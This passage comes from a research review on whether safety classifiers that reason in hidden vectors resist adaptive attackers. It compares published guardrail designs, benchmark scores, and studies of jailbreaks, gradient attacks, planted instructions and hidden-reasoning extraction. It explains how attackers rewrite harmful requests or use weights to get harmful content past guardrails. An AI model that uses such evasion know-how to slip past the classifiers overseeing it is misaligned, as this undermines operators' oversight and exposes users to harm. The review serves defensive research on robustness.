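# Are safety classifiers that reason in hidden states more or less robust to adaptive attackers?

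## Safety classifiers that reason in hidden states, and attackers who adapt

A guardrail, or safety classifier, is a separate model that reads what users send to a large language model and what the language model sends back, and labels each text safe or unsafe. The operator can then block the request, withhold the reply or pass the exchange to a person. A guardrail is easier to update because it is separate from the main model. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) point out in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* that training the main model itself to refuse harmful requests is expensive to repeat once the model is in service.

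Early guardrails gave their label immediately. From early 2025, some guardrails wrote out their reasons first, which made them more accurate but much slower. In April and May 2026, three research groups released guardrails meant to be both accurate and fast. These replace the written rationale with a handful of computations on the model's internal vectors before giving the label. Further designs followed later in the year. These guardrails are fast, and they do about as well on standard benchmarks as guardrails that reason in words. It is much less clear how well they resist an attacker who knows how they work and designs inputs to fool them.

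### Written reasoning and its price

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The stack outputs another vector at each position, called the hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It repeats this whole computation, called a forward pass, for each token it writes, because each new token must be added to the input before the model can produce the next one.

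A single-pass guardrail outputs little more than its verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, produces fewer than four tokens on average. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *GuardReasoner* that such models are less accurate than they could be, offer no explanation, and cope badly with harms outside the hand-made categories they learned from. They propose an explicit-reasoning guardrail, also called GuardReasoner, that writes a rationale in ordinary text and then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the response is harmful.

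GuardReasoner built its training data from existing moderation datasets. GPT-4o was given each prompt and response with the correct labels, and it wrote the reasoning steps in between. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps, or about 3.6 per example. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (hence names like GuardReasoner-8B) were then trained to produce both the rationale and the labels. A further round of training concentrated on borderline cases, where repeated sampling gave some right answers and some wrong ones. Because GPT-4o already had the correct labels, its rationales justify a given answer rather than record how anyone reached it. Two of the latent designs described below, CoLaGuard and REALGUARD, learn from the same rationales.

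Guardrails that write out their reasoning are slow. On one Nvidia H100 processor, Sai and colleagues measured 4,407.8 milliseconds per query for GuardReasoner-8B, which wrote 289 tokens on average. Their own latent-reasoning guardrail, CoLaGuard-8B, computes a few continuous vectors instead of writing a rationale. It took 342.0 ms and wrote 13 tokens. The two were almost equally accurate, with combined F1 scores, which balance missed harmful texts against false alarms, of 83.77 for GuardReasoner and 83.78 for CoLaGuard. Llama Guard 3 took only 110.6 ms but scored 75.55. A wait of more than four seconds on every message is hard to accept in a busy chat service, and this delay drove the move to latent reasoning more than any argument about security did.

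CoLaGuard-8B is faster than GuardReasoner because it uses six latent steps in place of about 275 tokens of written rationale, and each step takes about as long as a token. Sai and colleagues also timed CoLaGuard-8B without its latent steps and got 236.3 ms, so the six steps add about 106 ms, or 17.6 ms each. GuardReasoner takes roughly 15 ms per written token.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing design in *REALGUARD*, also timed both systems, using batches of eight inputs. They got 792 ms for GuardReasoner-8B and 58.65 ms for CoLaGuard-8B. Both times are far lower per input than in the first measurement, but the ratio between them, 13.5, is close to the 12.9 that Sai and colleagues report.

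Some guardrails instead cut the delay by writing shorter rationales or allowing them to be switched off. Others, such as ThinkGuard, give the label first and explain it afterwards. The REALGUARD team measured 37.5 ms for ThinkGuard-8B to reach its label and another 1,453 ms for it to write the explanation. An explanation written after the decision cannot inform it, so the REALGUARD team and others looked for a way to reason before the label without writing the reasoning out.

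### Feeding the hidden state back in

Most of these guardrails descend from Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, developed at Meta for logic and mathematics problems. The change it makes to a language model is small. In ordinary writing, the model takes the hidden state $h_t$ at position $t$, settles on one token, looks up that token's embedding, and feeds the embedding in at position $t+1$. Coconut skips the choice and the lookup. In latent mode $h_t$ itself becomes the next input, so that the sequence of inputs up to position $t$ reads

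$$E_t = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}]$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$, and position $i$ holds a marker that opens latent mode. A second marker closes it, and the model goes back to words. Each position in between is one latent step, and each costs one forward pass. The hidden states have already gone through the network's final normalisation layer, which keeps them from becoming too large.

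A hidden state can lean towards several continuations at once, but writing a token commits the model to one and discards information about the others. Hao and colleagues found signs that their model uses this extra information on a logic task that requires search. Its latent steps seemed to keep several possible next moves open and gradually drop the bad ones. The vectors are also continuous throughout, so calculus can describe how a small change at the start affects the end. This helps with training, but it also helps an attacker who has the model's weights.

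A model has to be trained to reason in latent steps. Hao and colleagues first train it on ordinary written reasoning. They then replace the first written step with latent steps, later the first two, and so on, training the model at each stage to produce the remaining text. The training loss ignores the latent positions, so the latent steps are trained only to help produce the text that follows, not to reproduce the sentences they replaced.

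A second method, CODI, achieves a similar result in a different way. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a student model, which reasons in continuous vectors, to give the right answer and to match, at specific reasoning steps, the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. Some guardrails borrow from Coconut, some from CODI, and some from both.

### One prompt through CoLaGuard

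In an example from the public model card for *CoLaGuard*, a user asks how to make explosives and the assistant says it cannot help. CoLaGuard should label the request harmful and the response unharmful.

The guardrail reads an instruction, the user's prompt, the assistant's response and a marker that starts the latent reasoning, which produces a hidden state $h$ that reflects everything so far. Plain Coconut would feed $h$ straight back in. Sai and colleagues avoid this because a pretrained language model has only received token embeddings as input, and hidden states differ from embeddings, so feeding them back unchanged can become unstable in larger models. They instead use the approach from *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), a method for general reasoning tasks that mixes the hidden state with a prediction of the next word.

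To make the mixture, the model computes its usual probabilities for the next token. It keeps only the likeliest candidates, enough to cover 90% of the probability, and rescales them so that they sum to one. Then it averages their embeddings with those weights:

$$e_{\text{pred}}(h) = \sum_{v} \tilde p(v \mid h)\, e(v)$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the candidates were "harmful" at 0.7 and "dangerous" at 0.3. The average would be a vector seven tenths of the way from the second word to the first, and it would correspond to neither. The next input combines this vector with the hidden state:

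$$\tilde e = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}(h), \qquad \alpha = 0.6$$

In the 8-billion-parameter version, a small trained network called the adapter then maps the result into the range of inputs the model normally receives. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula reduces to plain Coconut. With $\alpha = 0.6$, 40% of the mixture comes from the embeddings of real words, which loosely ties the recurrence to the vocabulary without restricting it to a single word.

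The model runs a forward pass on this vector, during which it can attend to the whole text, including the user's question. This produces a new hidden state, which the model mixes with a new prediction in the same way. The cycle runs six times for every input, easy or hard. A closing marker ends the latent stretch, and CoLaGuard then writes its two labels in a short fixed template. Nobody can read the six vectors, and Sai and colleagues acknowledge that biases inherited from the training rationales may be harder to spot than in a model that writes its reasons down.

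The guardrail learns to do this in stages. Sai and colleagues first train Llama 3.1 8B on the GuardReasoner data as an ordinary explicit-reasoning guardrail. To save computation, they leave out the question of whether the assistant refused. They then replace the written reasoning with latent computation, one step per stage. If an example's rationale has four steps, latent computation replaces the first step in the first stage, and the model must still write steps two to four and the labels. In the next stage, it writes only steps three and four before the labels. After the fourth stage, the labels come directly after the latent computation. Over the first 200 training steps of this replacement phase, $\alpha$ falls gradually from 1.0 to 0.6.

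The latent budget is six because about 80% of the training examples have six reasoning steps or fewer. Longer examples still have some text left after the sixth stage, and a final stage deletes it while keeping the budget at six. As in Coconut, the latent vectors have no targets of their own. Training shapes them only through the remaining rationale text and, in the end, through the labels.

### Other designs

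*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes Latent Policy Guardrail, a classifier that checks conversations against the operator's own rules. It is meant for companies whose rules change faster than anyone can retrain a guardrail. One such rule might be that a human-resources chatbot must not discriminate in hiring. LPG reads the list of rules together with the conversation and names any rule that the conversation breaks. It takes ten latent steps, four on the user's intent and six on which rules apply. Each new input is the previous hidden state after a learned projection.

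Its latent vectors receive far more direct supervision than CoLaGuard's. One part of the training loss concerns the verdict. Another pulls the hidden states towards those of a teacher that reasons in text, both where each stage ends and where the verdict begins. A third trains the model to reconstruct a short summary of the teacher's analysis from the latent vectors, and a fourth preserves the model's ability to reason in words. When Li and colleagues removed the part that imitates the teacher at the start of the verdict, which is the element closest to CODI, accuracy fell by almost 20 points, the largest drop from any single removal.

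REALGUARD is closer to Coconut because it feeds the hidden state back without mixing in a predicted word. It starts from trained GuardReasoner models and replaces their rationales with latent steps one task at a time, first for the request, then for refusal, then for the response. Its distinctive feature is a variable number of latent steps. After each step it computes the probability that the reasoning is over, and it stops once that probability passes 0.7 or after six steps. The input text therefore influences how much computation the guardrail uses. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 1.6 steps and the 3-billion one 3.3. A separate small model can turn the latent vectors into an explanation when an auditor wants one. Training prevents the explanation model from influencing the guardrail, so optimizing the explanations does not change the vectors behind the decision.

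*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, which adds 32 artificial tokens to the model's vocabulary and appends them to every prompt. Eight are meant to hold the most innocent reading of the prompt, eight the most harmful reading, and sixteen to weigh one against the other. The model processes the text and all 32 tokens in a single forward pass, without recurrence, and later tokens can attend to earlier ones. Training pulls the tokens' hidden states towards those of a teacher that writes out both readings in full. It also requires that a companion module be able to recover the teacher's text from these hidden states, and unlike in REALGUARD, this requirement shapes them.

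*DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety classifier for AI agents. Its input is a trajectory, the full record of a user's requests, the agent's thoughts, its calls to software tools and their results. The evidence of danger may be only a few lines among thousands. A component called the Extractor compresses the trajectory into a small block of vectors, the draft. A second component, the Reasoner, uses both the draft and the original trajectory to label the trajectory safe or unsafe. Both components are trained only on labels of whether each trajectory was safe.

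| Guardrail | Described by | How each latent state arises | How many | What supervises the latent states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard | Sai and colleagues | Previous hidden state, mixed 0.6 to 0.4 with a predicted word embedding | Six, always | Remaining rationale text and the labels |
| LPG | Li and colleagues | Previous hidden state after a learned projection | Ten: four for intent, six for policy | Verdict, a teacher's hidden states, summaries of the teacher's analysis |
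| REALGUARD | Liu and colleagues | Previous hidden state, fed back directly | Up to six; stops when the end-of-reasoning probability passes 0.7 | Remaining rationale text, the end-of-reasoning marker and the labels |
| LR-GUARD | Islam and colleagues | Learned input tokens, all processed in one forward pass | 32 | A teacher's hidden states and label probabilities, correct labels, recovery of the teacher's text |
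| DRAFT | Wang and colleagues | An Extractor maps the whole trajectory to a block of vectors | Adjustable; about 16 works best | The safety label alone |

"Latent reasoning" thus covers different designs. CoLaGuard, LPG and REALGUARD repeatedly feed their own output back in as input, so an argument about what happens to a small disturbance over those repetitions applies to them. It doesn't apply to LR-GUARD, which has no such loop. The differences in supervision could matter too, since a vector that must match a teacher's hidden state is more constrained than one that only has to be useful.

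The published speed-ups need similar care. Li and colleagues report 748 ms per query for LPG on an older A100 processor, about eleven times faster than a general model of similar size that reasons in text. DRAFT takes 183 ms, compared with 155 ms for the same kind of model with ordinary fine-tuning and no draft. LR-GUARD takes 70 ms to give only a safe-or-unsafe verdict, which is 133 times faster than its teacher. Its full output, which also quotes the offending phrases, takes 505 ms, or 19 times faster than the teacher. Islam and colleagues warn that differences in hardware, batch size and evaluation settings rule out a direct comparison between papers. The comparison between CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner is the most reliable of these because both learned from the same data and two groups have timed them side by side.

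### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a description of the attacker. Researchers call this description a threat model, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) breaks it down into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker evades a guardrail by getting harmful content labelled safe. The opposite error, labelling a harmless message unsafe, annoys users and costs the operator business, but it lets nothing dangerous through. The altered text must also still do its harmful work. For a prompt, this means the protected model must understand the harmful request and answer it, even though the guardrail labelled it safe.

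What the attacker controls is text. For a prompt this control is direct. For a response it is indirect, since the protected model writes the response, and for an agent's trajectory it may extend to a web page or document that the agent opens along the way. It does not extend to the latent vectors. Write $x$ for the text, $z_1(x), \dots, z_6(x)$ for the six vectors that CoLaGuard computes from it, and $D$ for the last stage, which produces the label:

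$$\text{label} = D\big(x, z_1(x), \dots, z_6(x)\big)$$

The attacker chooses only $x$, and everything else follows from it. Some vector may well flip the verdict if written directly into the network, but the attacker can't use it unless some text produces it. Experiments that disturb hidden states directly therefore give the experimenter a power that the attacker lacks. The formula also contains $x$ twice. CoLaGuard can still attend to the original text when it writes its labels, so the text affects the verdict both through the latent vectors and directly. DRAFT's Reasoner likewise reads the trajectory as well as the draft. An attack on such a guardrail can work by either route, so it could still succeed through the direct one even if the latent steps resisted every disturbance.

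*Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes black-box attackers, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box attackers, who also see its gradients, activations and weights. Gradients are especially useful because they show in which direction, and how strongly, each piece of the input moves the score for "safe", so the attacker can run a guided search instead of relying on trial and error. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a gray-box level between these two and a no-box level below them, in which the attacker has no direct access to the model. It also gives the usual reason for testing with full access, which is that white-box attacks are the strongest and so measure a defence most accurately.

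White-box access is realistic for these systems because the weights of both CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner are public. A company that trains its own guardrail and keeps it private faces a weaker attacker, who learns only from which messages get through.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, designs the attack against it and revises the attack after each failure. Adaptiveness is separate from level of access. An attacker with only black-box access can adapt by watching what the guardrail blocks, and one with the full weights may still run a stock attack that ignores how the guardrail works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says that resisting attacks that take no account of the defence is necessary but not sufficient, and that an evaluation using only such attacks is "of very limited utility". It recommends that evaluators work out why a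 defence might cause existing attacks to fail, and then build attacks that get round that reason.

The guardrail papers mostly report static adversarial tests, which use a fixed set of attack prompts written without reference to the classifier under test. Five of the thirteen benchmarks on which Liu, Gao and colleagues evaluated GuardReasoner contain adversarial prompts, and CoLaGuard's evaluation draws on the same collections. These date from 2023 and 2024, as does WildJailbreak, a larger set of disguised harmful requests on which REALGUARD and LR-GUARD are also tested. Their compilers could not have had latent reasoning guardrails in mind, because none existed yet. So when Sai and colleagues call CoLaGuard robust, they mean that it classifies well on fixed benchmarks, some of which include hostile prompts. They list adaptive adversaries as future work.

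The literature supports three positions on how latent reasoning affects robustness to adaptive attackers. The first is that it makes a guardrail more robust because it keeps what the model learned from written safety rationales, which a classifier trained only on labels never had. The second is that it makes a model easier to attack. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found this for current latent reasoners in general, especially when the attacker has white-box access. The third is that it makes little difference, which would fit the finding in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) that a small single-pass classifier keeps pace with a far larger guardrail that reasons in text.

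## The case that latent reasoning makes a safety classifier more robust

Latent-reasoning guardrails could be harder to fool because they are trained on written safety rationales, use extra computation on each text before labeling it, and produce no readable rationale for an attacker to study. No single paper argues for all three points. The evidence comes partly from the guardrails themselves and partly from chat models that reason at length, and not all of it applies to a small classifier.

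### What written rationales teach

A guardrail trained only on labels can get most of them right by relying on subject matter and wording. If most training prompts that mention explosives are harmful, the guardrail can learn to treat the word as evidence of harm, and it may miss a harmful request that avoids the word. A rationale also gives the reason for the label, such as what the person is asking for, who could be hurt, and why a fictional setting does not change the answer. A model that learns to produce these reasons should cope better with disguised requests, and latent steps are meant to preserve this ability without writing out the text. Sai and colleagues make this argument and call single-pass guardrails brittle on ambiguous and adversarial inputs.

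Liu and colleagues ran the most useful test of this on hostile prompts, comparing REALGUARD with CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner on 3,095 adversarial examples. Of these, 2,210 came from WildJailbreak, 796 from WildGuardTest and 89 from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. The scores below are F1. The last column weights each collection by its size, so WildJailbreak accounts for 71% of it.

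| Guardrail | Reasoning | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | WildJailbreak | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-1B | Written | 82.12 | 94.05 | 95.49 | 92.01 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | Written | 84.85 | 95.29 | 97.20 | 93.97 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Written | 85.32 | 94.67 | 96.60 | 93.64 |
| REALGUARD-1B | Latent | 81.82 | 92.12 | 91.77 | 89.22 |
| REALGUARD-3B | Latent | 84.44 | 95.29 | 97.46 | 94.05 |
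| REALGUARD-8B | Latent | 83.84 | 95.29 | 95.65 | 92.60 |
| CoLaGuard-8B | Latent | 86.53 | 94.67 | 88.47 | 88.15 |

REALGUARD-3B has the highest overall score, but it leads GuardReasoner-3B by only 0.08 points, which is too small to be meaningful. For comparison, REALGUARD-3B's score on the ordinary request benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.90 across three training runs. GuardReasoner, which reasons explicitly, scored higher at the other two sizes, by 2.8 points at 1B and 1.0 at 8B. So REALGUARD kept most of GuardReasoner's performance on disguised prompts but showed no sign of improving on it.

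CoLaGuard-8B has the best score of all on WildGuardTest and the worst on WildJailbreak, where it is 7.2 points below REALGUARD-8B. Both models feed hidden states back and learned from the same rationales, so neither feature guarantees good results on an unfamiliar style of disguise. The difference may come from training. REALGUARD starts from finished GuardReasoner models, which had an extra round of training on borderline cases that CoLaGuard did not have.

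On WildJailbreak, REALGUARD-3B also beats the larger REALGUARD-8B. The smaller model takes about twice as many latent steps on average, which could explain some of its lead. But GuardReasoner-3B beats GuardReasoner-8B on the same prompts with no latent steps, so REALGUARD probably inherited at least part of this difference from the models it started from.

Islam and colleagues also tested LR-GUARD on WildJailbreak, where it caught 96.70% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 97.85. ARBITER, the teacher that writes out its reasoning, caught 96.15% of the harmful prompts and had an F1 of 97.64, so the latent guardrail again roughly matched its explicit counterpart. Since LR-GUARD has no recurrence, this result is better evidence that learning from a teacher's reasoning helps than that repeated latent steps do.

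These F1 scores are less impressive than they look. LR-GUARD's error rates imply that the test contains about 9.5 harmful prompts for every harmless one, so a guardrail that labelled everything harmful would score about 95. If the 2,210 WildJailbreak examples in the REALGUARD test have the same mix, REALGUARD-8B barely beats that baseline, and REALGUARD-1B and CoLaGuard-8B fall below it. CoLaGuard-8B's score of 88.47 would then mean that it missed between 12% and 21% of the harmful prompts, depending on how many harmless ones it flagged.

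The adversarial test prompts also resemble the data these guardrails were trained on. GuardReasoner's training data include the training portions of WildGuard and ToxicChat, and the test portions of both make up part of the REALGUARD test. LR-GUARD was trained on WildGuardMix, the parent collection of WildGuardTest. WildJailbreak is a separate collection, which Islam and colleagues call out-of-domain for LR-GUARD. But six of the eight researchers who made WildGuardMix also worked on WildJailbreak, and both collections appeared in 2024, so they may well disguise requests in similar ways.

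A more serious gap is that neither test shows what the rationales contributed. Measuring that would require training a single-pass guardrail from the same base model on the same examples, with labels but no rationales, and scoring it on the same hostile prompts. Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ordinary benchmarks, using GuardReasoner models trained further on labels alone. Averaged over all three tasks, these controls scored 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 points below REALGUARD at the three sizes. This slightly favours latent reasoning, but the controls had already learned from rationales before the label-only training. At 3B, the control was also level with REALGUARD at judging requests (81.33 against 81.24), the task that matters most when the attacker writes the prompt.

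### More computation for each input

Latent steps might make a classifier more robust simply because they add computation. The best evidence that computation protects a model comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), which varied how long OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini could reason and measured how often attacks succeeded. The models were not trained against these attacks or warned about them.

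In many of the tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker wrote to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This held even for attackers who adapt. One was a program that had up to 25 attempts and received a description of each failure before trying again. Another had the model's weights and used gradients to optimise input vectors directly, which nobody can do through ordinary text. Longer reasoning helped against this attacker on nearly all tasks, although it could still succeed almost every time if it had enough unrestricted vectors.

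Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels took about the same number, 15.6 to 16.8.

An important exception is the case closest to what a guardrail does, where the attacker wants help with something harmful. The attacking program succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned, usually by rewriting the request until the harmful purpose no longer showed. The model's answers then often broke none of OpenAI's rules, though an outside grading method still counted them as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules for this more than weak reasoning. They compare the model to a judge, who applies the law more reliably with more time but cannot close the gaps in it. Guardrails regularly have to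 judge such borderline requests. Longer reasoning did improve o1's results on much the same kind of request when the attacks came from a fixed set of 35 known techniques instead of an adaptive program, though differences in grading may explain some of the contrast.

Attackers can target the amount of reasoning a model does. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and fail more often, though o1-preview mostly resisted it. At every setting but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than on the median run. An attacker cannot change the number of reasoning steps in CoLaGuard, which is fixed at six, but may have some influence over the number in REALGUARD, which varies.

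Later work on open models found the same pattern. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, at reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. More reasoning helped the models ignore instructions planted in a document. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. More reasoning also helped the models keep secrets contained in their prompts. It made almost no difference to how they handled plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of these at every budget.

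Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit instructions in the prompts, such as an order to ignore anything else in the document. They argue that a model is more likely to notice and follow these instructions if it reasons for longer. If they are right, longer reasoning would help a guardrail like LPG, which reads the operator's rules along with each conversation, more than one that relies on a general sense of harm learned in training. Nobody seems to have tested this.

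*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation improves robustness more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and when the model is already fairly robust. This would fit the good results on WildJailbreak. The benefit may be smaller against an adaptive attacker, who can look for inputs unlike the training data.

It is also doubtful whether latent guardrails use enough computation for any of this to apply. CoLaGuard-8B's six latent steps take six forward passes, compared with more than 250 for GuardReasoner-8B's written rationale, and REALGUARD-8B averages only 1.06 steps on WildGuardTest. The experiments on open models used budgets of at least 100 tokens. At 8B, Liu and colleagues measured 56.8 ms per input for REALGUARD and 67.7 ms for their label-only control, which has no latent steps. Since REALGUARD ran no slower than the control, extra computation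 is unlikely to explain much of its performance.

A small amount of extra reasoning may not help. In some of the arithmetic tests on o1, attacks succeeded more often as reasoning increased from a very low level, then less often as it increased further. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's pattern at all.

Six latent steps could still achieve more than six written tokens, because a hidden state carries more information than a token. Sai and colleagues tested whether the steps matter by running a trained CoLaGuard-8B with fewer of them. Its combined F1 was 80.92 with no latent steps, 82.31 with two, 82.43 with four and 83.78 with all six. The steps therefore seem to help, but part of the drop may come from running the guardrail with fewer steps than the six it always had by the end of training. Even with none, it kept 5.4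 points of its 8.2-point lead over Llama Guard 3, so about two thirds of that lead must come from something else, presumably what the model learned in training. All of these scores are for fixed benchmarks, so they don't show whether the steps help against an attacker.

### A rationale that nobody can read

An attacker who can read why a message failed knows what to change in the next one, but has to guess if the only reply is a refusal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) base a defence on this idea in *Resolving the Security-Auditability Dilemma with Auditable Latent Chain-of-Thought Alignment*. Their method, ALCA, is for chat models and is not a guardrail, but their paper comes closer than any of the guardrail papers to testing latent safety reasoning under attack.

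ALCA identifies two dangers in written safety reasoning and tries to remove both. The reasoning shows the attacker which considerations led to the refusal, and it places harmful details in the model's own context, from which the model may copy them into its answer. In ALCA, a small classifier reads a hidden state from one of the model's middle layers after each reasoning step and predicts whether the next step will concern safety. If so, the model stops writing and runs six latent steps, feeding each hidden state back in as the next input, as Coconut does. Training pulls the last of the six hidden states towards that of a teacher that has read the same step in words, and it requires the text that follows to stay the same. An auditor can recover the reasoning with a secret input vector that no user's text can supply.

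Before testing ALCA, Wang, Tang and colleagues ran an experiment with written reasoning only. An attack that revises its prompts succeeded 68.4% of the time against a model with no safety reasoning, 76.3% when the attacker could see the model's written safety reasoning, and 25.9% when the attacker could not see the same reasoning. This is strong evidence that visible reasoning helps an attacker, and evidence that hiding the text provides much of the benefit without latent steps. Some of the 25.9% came from harmful material in the hidden reasoning, which users would not receive. Counting only the final answers, the attack succeeded 11.6% of the time.

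The main tests covered three chat models and four attack methods. On average, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time with no defence, 21.7% with STAIR and 9.0% with ALCA. STAIR writes out its safety reasoning, and hiding that reasoning from the attacker lowered the average to 15.7%. Concealment thus accounts for nearly half of ALCA's advantage over STAIR. The remaining 6.7 points could come from the latent steps or from other differences in training.

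The averages combine attacks with very different results. Against prompts that use persuasion, Llama-3-8B failed 29.5% of the time with visible reasoning, 19.8% with hidden reasoning and 9.0% with ALCA. Against the one attack that uses gradients, the rates were 5.4%, 5.6% and 5.8%, so ALCA gave Llama-3-8B no extra protection against the kind of attack that becomes possible once a model's weights are public. This makes sense because a search guided by gradients can work without a readable explanation.

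All four attacks are adaptive, as the paper says, in that each uses the target model's responses or gradients to improve its prompts. But they are standard methods that predate ALCA, and the description of the tests mentions no attack built around the classifier that triggers latent reasoning or around the latent steps themselves. The tests therefore lack an attacker who adapts to ALCA itself. Training and evaluation also both used prompts from the AdvBench benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that benchmark.

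ALCA provides the best available evidence that a few latent steps can matter under attack. Attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time with one step, 11.2% with three and 9.1% with six, and more steps brought no further gain. This effect is much clearer than the one Sai and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks. However, it comes from a single study of a chat model, which does a different job from a guardrail.

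For a start, a guardrail has little to leak. In the experiments on open models, Wu and colleagues counted visible reasoning as a failure whenever it contained the harmful or secret material, whatever the final answer said. Longer reasoning then made things worse. If each token has at least a small chance $p$ of containing such material, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens satisfies

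$$P(L) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the bound is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. By this measure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to under 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that in successful attacks on a model with hidden written reasoning, 68.4% of the three-token sequences in the harmful answer had already appeared in the reasoning, compared with 12.1% for ALCA. Copying from the reasoning into the answer would explain this, but the two could also overlap because both draw on the same knowledge. Neither problem matters much for a guardrail, whose only external output is a decision to block or allow.

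A rationale could help an attacker plan the next attempt if the attacker can read it, but most operators have no reason to show users a guardrail's rationale. The guardrail sends its text to the operator's software, which acts on the label and can discard the rest. With either GuardReasoner or CoLaGuard, an outside attacker then learns only whether the message got through. People do sometimes extract hidden reasoning from chat models. In one competition, they extracted it at least ten times each from o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. But chat models reply directly to the attacker, which guardrails normally don't do.

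The argument is stronger when the attacker runs a private copy of the guardrail. Anyone who downloads GuardReasoner can read its rationale for any prompt, whereas a copy of CoLaGuard gives only unreadable vectors. But an attacker with a copy also has the gradients, and the ALCA results suggest that hiding the reasoning does little against attacks that use them. Designs that can turn their latent states back into text may also lose this advantage. When ALCA's decoded reasoning was visible, the average success rate of attacks rose from 9.0% to 29.2%, partly because harmful text in that reasoning now counted as a success. To deny attackers a readable rationale, an operator of REALGUARD or LR-GUARD would have to keep the explanation component private.

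### What the guardrail tests leave out

The papers on CoLaGuard, REALGUARD and LR-GUARD report no test against an adaptive attacker. The limitations that Liu and colleagues list for REALGUARD concern larger models, longer conversations and changing policies, not adaptive attackers.

None of these papers measures how many attempts an attacker needs either, though the human testers did for o1-preview. Even with LR-GUARD's miss rate of 3.30% on WildJailbreak, an attacker who drew harmful prompts from that collection at random and learned nothing from failure would have a better than even chance of getting one past the guardrail within 21 tries, if each try were independent.

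## The case that latent reasoning makes a model easier to attack

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* provides the main evidence that latent reasoning makes a model easier to attack. Chen, Li and colleagues attacked eight latent reasoning models that solve arithmetic problems or answer questions about images. None of the eight is a guardrail. Researchers usually explain this kind of weakness in three ways. Vectors can change by small amounts, unlike words, errors carry over from each latent step to the next, and the model has only a few steps in which to catch a mistake.

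### Why choosing a word might protect a model

When a model reasons in words, a disturbance too small to change its top-scoring token leaves the embedding passed to the next step unchanged. A latent step passes on the hidden state itself, including any error in it.

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe the choice of a token as a reset. They prove that disturbances too small to change any token cannot change the outcome of a written chain, however long it is. This follows almost directly from the definition, so it matters more how large a disturbance has to be before a token changes. If the model gives its first choice a probability $p$, the gap between the top two scores satisfies

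$$\Delta \ge \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.4 when $p$ is 0.6. Written reasoning therefore offers the most protection where the model is confident about the next word.

For latent steps, Zou and colleagues work out how far errors can build up. Suppose that each step adds independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the $d$ components of the hidden state, and that one step can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$. After $M$ steps, the expected squared error satisfies

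$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_M\|^2 \le d\sigma^2\,\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}$$

where the fraction becomes $M$ if $L = 1$. With six steps, the limit is 2.6 times the noise from a single step if $L$ is 0.8, 6 times if $L$ is 1, and 18 times if $L$ is 1.2. The theorem states this as an equality, but the proof supports only an upper limit. It shows that errors could compound, not that they do so in any particular model.

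Zou and colleagues also added random noise to two versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, as it worked on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The version that reasoned in words kept its accuracy until the noise reached a threshold, then failed abruptly. The latent version lost accuracy from the lowest noise levels. However, the test was easier on the written version. The latent model received fresh noise at every step in the vector it passed to the next step, whereas the written model received noise only in the last hidden state before it chose a word, where small disturbances could not carry over to the next step.

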